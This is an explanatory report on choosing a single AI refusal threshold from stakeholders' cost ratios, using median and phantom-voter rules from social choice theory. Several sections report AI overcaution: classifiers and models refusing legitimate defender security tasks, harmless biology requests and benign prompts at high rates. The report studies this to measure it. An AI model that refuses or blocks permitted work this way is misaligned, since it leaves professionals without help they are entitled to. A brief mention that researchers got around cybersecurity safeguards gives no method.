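# Median and phantom-voter rules for choosing a single AI refusal threshold

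## What a refusal threshold is and how a cost ratio sets it

A refusal threshold is the estimated probability of harm at or above which an AI system declines a request. Some requests to assistants built on large language models are plainly innocent and some are plainly dangerous, but there is a wide range in between where the same words could come from a nurse or a poisoner. The developer has to set a single threshold somewhere in that range. Where it belongs depends on how much worse it is to help with something harmful than to refuse something harmless, and people disagree about that, sometimes by a factor of a hundred.

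Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, includes several rules for this kind of problem. The median rule puts all the reported figures in order and adopts the middle one. A generalized version adds phantom votes, which are fixed reports that the designer chooses in advance. Both rules are attractive because nobody gains by exaggerating, under conditions economists have worked out exactly. No AI developer appears to choose its threshold this way, so the application to refusals is a proposal. It draws on theorems and laboratory evidence, and it starts from simple arithmetic that links a threshold to a judgement about costs.

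### Scores, cut-offs and two errors

A refusal can come from the main model, which is trained to decline certain requests, or from a classifier, a separate and usually smaller program that screens the text. The classifier is easier to reason about because its score is explicit. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design. A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, a final layer takes a weighted sum of them, and a squashing function maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The system blocks any text that scores above the cut-off.

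The same classifier can behave very differently under different cut-offs. Kezins and colleagues tested one cut-off that balanced catching harmful text against sparing harmless text, and another set at the lowest score of any harmful example in their evaluation set, so that it caught all of them. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, moving from the balanced cut-off to the cautious one raised the share of harmful content that they could certify as caught from 55% to 100%. The cautious cut-off also catches any harmless text that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring harmful example.

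A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. With a fixed classifier, these errors trade off, since lowering the cut-off can only add refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The relation is much looser between different systems. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between the two error rates (−0.03). Some models do fail in opposite directions. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran a set of models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks and found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, flagged 10% and missed 54%. But a poor classifier can do badly on both errors, and no choice of threshold fixes that. Airavata, one of the models in the audit, refused 40.7% of harmless requests while still complying with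 11.7% of harmful ones.

One way to pick a threshold is to fix a budget for one error and minimise the other. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) does this for a filter with a lower and an upper threshold on the request and a third threshold for reviewing the answer. At a fixed budget of refusals on harmless test prompts, tuning the three together brought the share of unsafe prompts answered on one benchmark down to 12.5%. The refusal rate on fresh prompts exceeded the budget, so a threshold tuned on a small sample may not hold elsewhere. Whoever sets the budget has also taken a view, perhaps without saying so, on how the two errors compare.

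### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The alternative is to state openly how the two errors compare. Let refusing a harmless request cost 1 unit and answering a harmful one cost *r* units, where *r* is the cost ratio. Correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful.

- If the system answers, the expected cost is *p* × *r*.
- If the system refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1.

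Refusing is the cheaper course when

*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*.

Adding *p* to both sides gives *p* × (1 + *r*) > 1, and dividing by 1 + *r* gives

*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

When the two courses have equal costs, the convention here is to refuse. The refusal threshold is therefore *t* = 1/(1 + *r*), and the cost ratio for a given threshold is *r* = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

A cost ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.1, a ratio of 99 gives 0.01, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.001. To check the middle case, imagine 100 requests that each have a 1% chance of being harmful. On average, one is harmful and 99 are not. Refusing them all and answering them all each cost 99 units, so a person with *r* = 99 is indifferent between the two. Once *r* is large, multiplying it by ten divides the threshold by about ten.

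The formula comes from cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal weight. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form with four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. In that form, the threshold is the extra cost of refusing a harmless request rather than answering it, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of answering a harmful request rather than refusing it. Elkan pointed out that the four costs have only one degree of freedom in how they affect decisions, so a single ratio from a stakeholder is enough to set the threshold. Elkan also noted that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Any refusal threshold below 0.5 leads to some decisions of this kind. With a cut-off of 0.01,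 for example, the system refuses requests just above the cut-off even though most of them are harmless.

The cost ratio depends on what a refused user gets instead, because only differences in cost matter. Suppose a flagged request goes to a weaker model whose reply keeps four-fifths of the value for an honest user and gives a malicious one no help. A mistaken refusal then costs 0.2 units instead of 1. Someone who began with *r* = 9 should now report 45, and the matching threshold drops from 0.10 to about 0.022, which justifies refusing more requests.

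Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this rule on automatic removal of toxic comments. Leaving up a toxic comment cost 5 and taking down an acceptable one cost 1, which puts the cut-off at 1/6, or 0.167. Yadav also tries ratios from 2 to 10, and calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applied the same reasoning to routing support tickets. A correct route cost 0, a human check 1 and a wrong route 5, so automatic routing was worthwhile only when the classifier was at least 80% sure. Gupta calls these costs illustrative and tells organisations to estimate their own. In both papers, one person chose the numbers. The rule gives a threshold once *r* is known, but it doesn't determine whose *r* to use.

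### Calibrated scores

The formula needs *p* to be a calibrated probability, meaning that it equals the actual share of harmful requests among those given that score. If requests scored 0.03 are calibrated, three in a hundred of them turn out to be harmful. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated. On a large set of online comments, Yadav found that when a cheap commercial classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.97, only 49% of human raters on average had called the comment toxic, and that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to about 0.24. A platform that applied the 0.167 cut-off to the raw scores would take down far more comments than its stated costs justified. Refitting the scores on labelled data roughly halved the average error on ordinary traffic, to 0.13, which is still large compared with a threshold of 0.167.

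Errors in the other direction do damage too. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example with *r* = 2 and hence a threshold of 1/3. With accurate probabilities, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/3 reduced the expected cost by 17.4%. An overconfident model eliminated this saving by estimating a true probability of 0.40 as 0.229, which is below the threshold.

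A standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by one number fitted on labelled data. Hu found that it cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in six general-purpose models, all of them overconfident. It changed no decisions because the models decide at 0.5, a score that temperature scaling doesn't change. The correction makes a large difference at the lower thresholds that matter for refusals. Hu's divisors ranged from 2.7 to 9. With a divisor of 2.7, a corrected probability of 0.10 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.0026; with a divisor of 9, it corresponds to about three in a billion. A developer who set a threshold of 0.10 on the uncorrected scores would therefore be enforcing a quite different cost ratio from the one intended.

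Test sets such as Hu's are half harmful by design, while real traffic is mostly harmless, and Elkan gives the formula for converting probabilities from one to the other. A score of 0.5 that is accurate on a balanced test set means a probability of only 0.01 where one request in a hundred is harmful. A stakeholder who wants a very low threshold, such as 0.001, is also relying on the classifier where there is the least evidence about its accuracy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a safety test needs 299 prompts without a harmful result to rule out a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of error. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

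### A panel of five

The running example is an invented panel of five members who have looked at the same system and accept its scores as calibrated. They differ only in how they weigh the two errors.

| Panel member | Cost ratio *r* | Threshold 1/(1 + *r*) | Refuse once the chance of harm reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer | 4 | 0.20 | 1 in 5 |
| Teachers' group | 9 | 0.10 | 1 in 10 |
| Civil-liberties group | 19 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
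| Health agency | 99 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Biosecurity group | 999 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |

A question about how a particular toxin acts on the body might score 0.03. The developer, the teachers and the civil-liberties group would want the system to answer it, while the health agency and the biosecurity group would want it to refuse. More facts about the request would not resolve the disagreement, because all five already agree on the 3% estimate.

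### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 shows that such disagreements are ongoing. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the use of one model's outputs to train a competitor). When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. The biology filter was so broad that most biology and chemistry requests went to the older model. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and conceded that they were "still stricter than would be ideal".

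The 5% figure counts every fallback, including the correct ones, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. It is also an average over users with very different needs. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The threshold can't be inferred from the 5% figure, because an accurate classifier with a very low cut-off could produce the same rate as a less accurate one with a higher cut-off.

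Complaints came quickly from people who work in the filtered fields. SecurityBrief quotes a security practitioner whose team found that terms central to routine defence, such as CVEs (public catalogue entries for known software flaws), often triggered the fallback. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" for launch. The restriction was close to total for biologists, and Anthropic acknowledged two months later that the model was still not usable for professional biology research. Some observers were more forgiving. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive but said Anthropic was within its rights to impose them.

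Figures from before the launch suggest how much mistaken refusals hinder defenders. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a study from the data company Scale, examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems in a sanctioned US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them outright. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Stating that the work was authorised also made refusal more likely. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts without that language, refusals dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%.

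Every request in Scale's data was legitimate, so the study measures only one of the two errors and can't show how many attackers the same caution stopped. Its findings on vocabulary also point to a fault in the estimate of *p* more than to a high *r*. If a defender's harmless request scores 0.3 because of its wording, the model will refuse it even at the app developer's threshold of 0.20. Better classifiers would fix that part of the problem. If a panel raised its threshold to compensate, the model would also let through dangerous requests with the same score.

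Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the export controls that the US government placed on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 12, three days after the launch. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that weaker models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

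The same post describes a "safety margin" in which Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on requests that it knows are probably benign. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which in this report's terms means a low threshold and so a high cost ratio. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic, while legitimate users whose requests were flagged would be frustrated and get a weaker model's answer. Anthropic weighed the two errors itself, under pressure from customers and a government. Neither post states a ratio or a numerical threshold, so outsiders can see only that it gave more weight to preventing misuse.

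On August 7, after the launch, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. With advice from outside experts, it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained the classifier on them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for that model because of its greater cyber capabilities, yet it also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the reduction as 60%. Both can be true if the newer classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more cleanly, leaving fewer harmless ones inside the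 margin. Vetted organisations can also apply for models with fewer blocks, such as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These engineering changes have reduced the number of disputed requests, but they don't determine what *r* should be for those that remain.

### Peaks, single peaks and strategy-proof rules

To combine the views of people who disagree in this way, three terms from social choice theory are needed.

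A stakeholder's peak is the threshold, or the equivalent cost ratio, that the stakeholder likes best. The health agency's peak is a threshold of 0.01, or a cost ratio of 99.

A stakeholder's preferences are single-peaked if they like thresholds less and less as these move away from their peak in either direction. The teachers' group, with its peak at 0.10, prefers 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.01. The definition doesn't restrict comparisons across the peak, so the group may prefer 0.05 to 0.20 or the reverse. It excludes a member who would be content with 0.20 or 0.001 but detests everything in between. If stakeholders judge thresholds by expected cost, a short proof from the cost formula shows that their preferences are single-peaked.

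A rule is strategy-proof if no one can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose the teachers' group and the health agency agree to adopt the lower of their two reported thresholds. With honest reports of 0.10 and 0.01, the result is 0.01. The health agency gets its peak, so it can't gain by misreporting. The teachers would like a higher threshold, but any report above 0.01 doesn't change the result, and any report below 0.01 moves it further from what they want. The same reasoning works for any other pair of peaks, so neither side ever has a reason to misreport. The rule does favor the stricter party, because it always adopts that party's threshold.

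## What to ask stakeholders and how to check that each has one peak

Adopting the lower of two reported thresholds is safe from misreporting only because each side likes thresholds less the further they lie from its peak. Saporiti (2009) recalls in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, without any restriction on preferences and with at least three possible outcomes, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides. So a developer who wants to use a median has to know whether each stakeholder's preferences over thresholds have a single peak. If a stakeholder reasons by expected cost and accepts the scores, the developer can work this out from the cost formula.

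### The slope of expected cost

Suppose the scores are calibrated and everyone agrees on which requests are harmful. Let *g*(*t*) be the density of scores at *t*, so that a narrow band of width *d* just above *t* contains about *g*(*t*) × *d* requests. Now raise the threshold from *t* to *t* + *d*. The system answers the requests inside the band instead of refusing them, and nothing else changes. For stakeholder *i*, whose cost ratio is *rᵢ*, answering one of these requests costs *t* × *rᵢ* on average, while refusing it would have cost 1 − *t*. Per unit of threshold, expected cost therefore changes by

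slope = *g*(*t*) × [*t* × *rᵢ* − (1 − *t*)] = *g*(*t*) × (1 + *rᵢ*) × (*t* − *tᵢ*),

where *tᵢ* = 1/(1 + *rᵢ*) is the stakeholder's peak.

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign of the slope depends only on whether *t* is below or above *tᵢ*. Expected cost falls until the threshold reaches the peak and rises after it, as single-peaked preferences require. The mix of requests enters only through *g*(*t*), so a surge in homework questions or attacks can't move the peak or create a second one.

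The mix does affect how a stakeholder compares thresholds on opposite sides of the peak. Take the teachers' group, with *r* = 9 and a peak at 0.10, and suppose 100 requests score 0.07 and 10 score 0.15. A threshold of 0.05 refuses the first batch, so the teachers lose 0.3 units more per request than if it were answered, or 30 units in all. A threshold of 0.20 answers the second batch, so they lose 0.5 units more per request than if it were refused, or 5 units in all. They therefore prefer 0.20. If the batch sizes were swapped, the losses would be 3 and 50 units, and they would prefer 0.05. A stakeholder's peak is therefore not enough to predict the rest of the ranking.

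Some score ranges may also contain no requests. If no request scores between 0.02 and 0.05, every threshold in that gap leads to the same decisions, so the loss curve is flat there and a stakeholder whose peak lies in the gap is indifferent among its thresholds. This is not a problem, because loss still never falls as the threshold moves away from the peak.

### When a stakeholder reads the scores differently

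A stakeholder may not accept that a score of 0.03 means a 3% chance of harm. Let *qᵢ*(*s*) be the share of requests with score *s* that stakeholder *i* believes to be harmful. The same argument then gives a slope of

*g*(*t*) × (1 + *rᵢ*) × (*qᵢ*(*t*) − *tᵢ*).

Whatever the mix of requests, there is one peak if *qᵢ* rises through *tᵢ* exactly once. The peak lies at the score where this happens, which need not equal *tᵢ*. (If *qᵢ* is always below *tᵢ*, the stakeholder wants the system to answer everything, and if it is always above, to refuse everything. Each of these is also a single peak.)

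If a stakeholder's belief about the harmful share rises steadily with the score, it meets the condition for any cost ratio. A poorly calibrated classifier therefore still allows single peaks, as long as it puts requests in the right order. Some misordering is also acceptable if the resulting dips in the believed share don't cross *tᵢ*. Suppose a stakeholder thinks the harmful share rises to 6%, dips to 3% and then rises steadily. With a cost ratio of 19 (*tᵢ* = 0.05), this stakeholder has two peaks. With a ratio of 9 (*tᵢ* = 0.10) or 99 (*tᵢ* = 0.01), there is only one, because the dip doesn't cross *tᵢ*. Contested categories can produce such dips.

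The derivation rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail:

- The cost ratio is constant. A health agency might put a ratio of 99 on questions about poisons and 5 on questions about drug doses. If the dosage questions tend to get the higher scores, the agency can have two peaks over a common threshold.
- The stakeholder reasons by expected cost, so that a hundred harmful answers are a hundred times as bad as one. A company that would regard its reputation as lost after the first serious incident might want a threshold strict enough to prevent any incident or, failing that, a lenient one, and dislike everything in between.
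- The score ranks requests as the stakeholder would, at least around *tᵢ*.

The second assumption is stronger than necessary. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) covers any quasiconcave performance measure, meaning that a blend of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Such measures also have a single best point along the curve of achievable error rates. The company worried about its reputation falls outside this class because it considers the blend the worst outcome.

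### Shared labels and a score that misorders requests

Now suppose that everyone agrees on which requests are harmful but the classifier gets the order wrong, so that some band of low scores contains more harm than a band of higher ones. Some stakeholders will then have two peaks, but stakeholders can still be ordered by *rᵢ*. For any two thresholds, let *H* be the number of harmful requests that the stricter one refuses and the more lenient one answers, and let *B* be the number of harmless ones. A stakeholder prefers the stricter threshold when *rᵢ* × *H* > *B*, that is, when *rᵢ* > *B*/*H*. Each pair of thresholds therefore has one critical ratio, *B*/*H*, and stakeholders with *rᵢ* below it prefer the more lenient threshold.

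Economists call preferences with this pattern single-crossing. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) describes this as assuming that the voters, rather than the alternatives, form a one-dimensional spectrum. Here the stakeholders are ordered by cost ratio. The middle stakeholder's favourite threshold beats any other in a majority vote, because everyone on one side of the middle also prefers it to the alternative, and together with the middle stakeholder they are a majority.

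This result assumes that people vote honestly. Saporiti showed that when preferences are single-crossing, people have no incentive to misreport if the rule picks the median of the *n* reported peaks and *n* − 1 phantom votes, provided that each phantom sits on an alternative that some admissible preference ranks first. Even a group acting together cannot make all of its members better off by misreporting. The plain median is one of these rules. If the set of admissible preferences is as large as single-crossing allows, these are the only strategy-proof rules that treat people alike and choose any alternative that everyone ranks first.

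The condition on phantoms is easy to overlook because it isn't needed when preferences are single-peaked. Saporiti gives an abstract example of what goes wrong without it, and misordered scores can reproduce that example exactly. Suppose the possible thresholds are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20. Between 0.01 and 0.05, 10 requests are harmful and 90 are harmless. Between 0.05 and 0.20, only 5 are harmful and 95 are harmless. The table gives each stakeholder's loss relative to the strictest threshold.

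| Threshold | *r* = 99 | *r* = 15 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | +900 | +60 | −50 |
| 0.20 | +1,300 | +40 | −125 |

No cost ratio makes 0.05 the best of the three thresholds. Suppose the designer still puts one phantom there and another at 0.20. If the honest reports are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.20, the median of the reports and phantoms is 0.05, which is the worst option for the stakeholder with *r* = 15. By reporting 0.20 instead, that stakeholder moves the median to 0.20 and saves 20 units. The designer can prevent this by removing from the menu any threshold that no cost ratio would make best. Saporiti shows that everyone's preferences are single-peaked over the outcomes that remain possible.

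Saporiti's result guarantees that people whose true preferences are single-crossing gain nothing by misreporting them, even if they submit rankings that fit no cost ratio. The developer therefore doesn't need to police what people report, but does need everyone to accept the same labels for which requests are harmful. If stakeholders count different requests as harmful, they no longer share one *H* and one *B*, and ordering them by cost ratio may not order their preferences.

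### Which question to ask

The most direct way to learn a stakeholder's cost ratio is to ask how many harmless refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer. The reply doesn't depend on the classifier or the mix of requests, so it remains usable after the developer retrains the model. When the classifier misorders requests, the developer can also use the labelled data to find the best threshold for each reported ratio, which stakeholders could hardly do themselves.

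People find the question hard. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, interviewed ten people about software that screens for cancer. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to choose between two classifiers whose errors per 100 patients appeared side by side. A program used each answer to narrow the range of thresholds until it had a figure for that person. The resulting weights imply that people considered the worse error about 1.8 to 31 times as bad as the other, with six of the ten between 6 and 7. For nine people, the weights correctly predicted at least 87% of their choices in fifteen further comparisons. Some of those comparisons may have been easy, so it is hard to know how impressive that is without a baseline.

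The method carries over to refusals. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 would block 60 more harmful requests and refuse 3,000 more harmless ones. Someone who chooses the lower threshold considers answering a harmful request more than 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and someone who declines puts that ratio below 50. A few such choices bracket a person's ratio without requiring them to state it.

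The search needs a different scale, however. Ali and colleagues halved the range of thresholds until it was narrower than 0.05. The lowest threshold this procedure can return is about 0.016, a ratio of 63, so it couldn't reach the health agency's 99 or the biosecurity group's 999. For refusals, the questions should increase the ratio by a multiple each time, for example from 3 to 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a longer work on the same approach, recommends showing only the two kinds of error and describing the consequences of each for the people affected. It also suggests asking for an intuitive guess at the ratio, as a check.

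The two thresholds in each pair should also be far enough apart. In a small labelled sample, the harmful share varies erratically between neighbouring narrow bands of scores, and *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* warns that this variation can make even someone with a single peak give answers in an inconsistent order.

It makes more sense to ask stakeholders for the ratio, derive the threshold from it, and show them the result for confirmation than to ask for the threshold directly. The two questions are equivalent if the scores are calibrated, but 0.01 and 0.001 are almost the same point on a slider from 0 to 1, while their ratios differ by a factor of ten. Stakeholders using the slider also have to trust that its number is a real probability.

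A third option is to ask stakeholders what share of requests the system may refuse. Product managers will probably find this question natural, and at any one moment it preserves single peaks, because a lower threshold always means at least as many refusals. But the right rate changes with the traffic. Suppose 2% of requests score at least 0.01 in an ordinary month and 4% do during a wave of attacks. The health agency would want the system to refuse all of these requests in both months. If it had asked for a 2% refusal rate, the developer would have to raise the threshold during the attacks.

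Finally, stakeholders can give verdicts on sample requests. Verdicts are concrete, but each one mixes a view of how likely harm is with a view of how bad it would be. Telling them the request's score separates the two. A stakeholder who accepts that a request has a 3% chance of being harmful and still wants it refused has a cost ratio of at least 32. If the stakeholder rejects the 3% estimate, the disagreement is about *qᵢ*, and a cost ratio won't capture it.

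### How steady the answers are

Nobody appears to have asked the same people twice for a cost ratio on AI refusals. The closest evidence on ratios comes from *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023), which compares two ways of asking social media users to rate a platform's correct and mistaken decisions about hate speech. Half of the 136 people in the main survey gave open-ended numbers, and the other half used a 100-point scale. On the open-ended scale, missed hate speech scored −28.1 and wrongful flags −16.7, a ratio of about 1.7. On the 100-point scale, the scores were −62.4 and −51.0, a ratio of about 1.2. The paper's discussion describes wrongful flags as the more upsetting error, but missed hate speech scored worse on both scales. Raters agreed much more when they gave open-ended numbers (0.78 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

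In the same data, the choice of what to compare each error with is a bigger problem than the choice of scale. Users also gave positive ratings to correct decisions, especially when the platform left harmless posts alone. Under Elkan's general formula, each error should count as the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. On the open-ended scale, this makes missed hate speech 46.2 points worse than a correct catch, and a wrongful flag 53.0 points worse than correctly leaving the post up. The ratio of missed hate speech to wrongful flags drops from 1.7 to 0.87, so wrongful flags become the worse error. On the 100-point scale, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Anyone asking stakeholders about refusals therefore has to tell them what to compare each error with.

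People's verdicts on individual cases are also unstable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of their two studies, which had usable data from 52 participants, people gave their own usual answer over 99% of the time in easy cases but only 86–88% of the time in controversial ones. Only five participants never changed an answer. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. The changes were most common when the two patients' claims seemed nearly equal to the person choosing.

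Requests that score far below a stakeholder's peak reveal little about it. Requests near the peak reveal more, but the stakeholder may judge them differently next week. The developer can ask for several comparisons near the apparent peak and repeat them after a few weeks. If the answers scatter around one value, a middle value is a fair summary. If they drift, the stakeholder may have changed position, and the latest answers deserve more weight. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that some participants simplified their reasoning over time by dropping factors they had considered earlier, and that models trained on the answers of unstable participants made more errors as time passed. The developer should therefore give stakeholders a regular chance to revise their ratio.

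### Testing for a single peak

If a form asks for only one number, a stakeholder with two peaks will report one and the developer will never learn about the other. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2009) notes that requiring single-peaked reports would force people with other preferences to misreport them. Conitzer thinks single-peaked preferences are more plausible for numerical choices, such as the size of a budget, than for political candidates, but knew of no empirical study of how often voters have them.

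Seror (2026) has since measured something close to it in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*. In June 2024, just after the European elections, 469 French respondents rated two statements from 0 to 10, one that policy should support disadvantaged groups and one that it should support groups that contribute to the economy. They first answered freely. In 19 further rounds, linked sliders forced them to trade one answer off against the other, along lines that approached the answer space from different corners. Each constrained choice rules out some locations for the respondent's ideal pair of answers. Seror then computed the largest share of each respondent's 19 choices that could fit a single ideal point. The average share was 0.82.

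This is moderately encouraging. Simulated respondents who answered at random never got a perfect score, but presumably most real people didn't either, so the random average would be a more useful comparison. The test also checks only a necessary condition for single-peaked preferences. Nobody was paid for consistency, so a low score could mean a real second peak, confusion about the sliders or lack of effort. People may also have an ideal point on social policy but not on refusals.

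A developer can run a simpler test on its own panel by asking each stakeholder to rank five thresholds, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. It is better to shuffle the thresholds and describe each by its consequences (how many harmful requests are answered and how many harmless ones are refused), because people who see the numbers in order may give a tidier ranking than they otherwise would. The developer then puts the thresholds back in numerical order and checks whether the stakeholder ranked any of them below both of its neighbours. If not, the ranking has one peak.

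The health agency might rank the thresholds 0.01, 0.001, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, from best to worst, and pass. If it ranked them 0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.001, it would fail, because 0.05 lies between 0.01 and 0.10 but is ranked below both. Five thresholds make a reasonably demanding test. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings have a single peak, so someone answering at random would pass 13% of the time. With three thresholds, a random ranking would pass two times in three.

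Conitzer shows that if preferences are single-peaked along a known order, the number of paired questions needed to obtain a ranking grows only in proportion to the number of alternatives. But such shortcuts fill in the missing comparisons by assuming a single peak, so they can't test for one.

Stakeholders who fail the check should repeat the comparison that caused the failure, because people often change their minds on close calls and some failures will be slips. If they give the same answer, the next step is to ask what makes the middle threshold unattractive. They may be worried about a first incident, have different ratios for different subjects, or believe that the classifier scores some harmless material too high. Each reason calls for a different response. In the last case, better labels or a better classifier might remove the second peak.

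Under the median rule, one such stakeholder doesn't give the others a reason to misreport, because whether a person can gain by misreporting depends only on that person's own preferences. Dey, Nath and Shakya (2019), in *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling*, call this approximate truthfulness: if 95% of a population has single-peaked preferences along a known order, the median rule can be truthful for that 95%. A developer consulting thousands of users could test a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen users all produced rankings with one peak, the developer could rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with less than a 5% chance of error.

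## What goes wrong when reported ratios are averaged

Even if all five stakeholders report their cost ratios honestly, different ways of averaging those ratios give very different thresholds.

### Three averages of the same reports

The panel's ratios of 4, 9, 19, 99 and 999 have an ordinary average of 226, which gives a threshold of 0.0044. Their geometric mean (multiply the five ratios and take the fifth root) is about 37, which gives a threshold of 0.026. Averaging the five thresholds instead gives 0.072, equivalent to a ratio of about 13. The AI would refuse the toxin question that scores 0.03 under either average of the ratios, but answer it under the average of the thresholds.

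Averaging on either scale gives most of the weight to one end of the panel. On the ratio scale, the biosecurity group's 999 makes up 88% of the total. On the threshold scale, the app developer's 0.20 makes up 55% and the biosecurity group's 0.001 less than 1%. If the reports differ and every ratio is above 1, averaging ratios gives the strictest threshold, averaging thresholds gives the most lenient, and the geometric mean gives one in between.

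The average also depends on how the question is worded. If a form asked how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one, the honest replies would be 1/4, 1/9, 1/19, 1/99 and 1/999. Averaging these and inverting the result gives about 12, whereas the original wording gave 226. The geometric mean is 37 with either wording, which is an advantage of using it.

Averaging has a principle behind it. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that the equal-weight average is the only rule that gives a unanimous group what it wants and keeps the group's decision the same when two people change their minds by the same amount in opposite directions. But "the same amount" depends on the scale. Suppose the app developer moves from a threshold of 0.20 to 0.19 and the biosecurity group from 0.001 to 0.011. The thresholds move by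 equal amounts, but the app developer's ratio rises from 4 to about 4.3 while the biosecurity group's falls from 999 to about 90. Choosing to average thresholds means treating these two changes as cancelling out.

### What one member can gain by exaggerating

Suppose one member exaggerates while the other four stay honest. If the biosecurity group reports a ratio of 1,000,000, the average passes 200,000 and the system refuses almost everything, which is far stricter than the group wants. It would do better to report 4,864, which makes the average exactly 999, the ratio it wants. The app developer can barely lower the average on this scale, since even reporting a ratio of 0 only moves it from 226 to 225.2.

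If the panel averages thresholds instead of ratios, the advantage shifts to the app developer. The other four thresholds add up to 0.161, so the app developer gets exactly its 0.20 by reporting 0.839. Taken at face value, that report means refusing a harmless request is about five times as bad as answering a harmful one. The biosecurity group can report no lower than 0, which lowers the average only from 0.0722 to 0.0720.

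The geometric mean reduces the effect of exaggeration on both sides. A report of 1,000,000 from the biosecurity group raises the mean only from 37 to about 147, and the group would have to report roughly 15 billion to get 999. The app developer would need to report about 0.00006 to get its ratio of 4. Such figures might embarrass the people who submit them, but both sides still gain from moving in that direction. Francis Galton described the general problem in 1907, when he wrote that averaging gives power "to cranks in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019, *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*).

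### When everyone exaggerates

The honest members would presumably change their reports in response. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out what happens when all members respond to each other. They assume that everyone has single-peaked preferences and look for an equilibrium, a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

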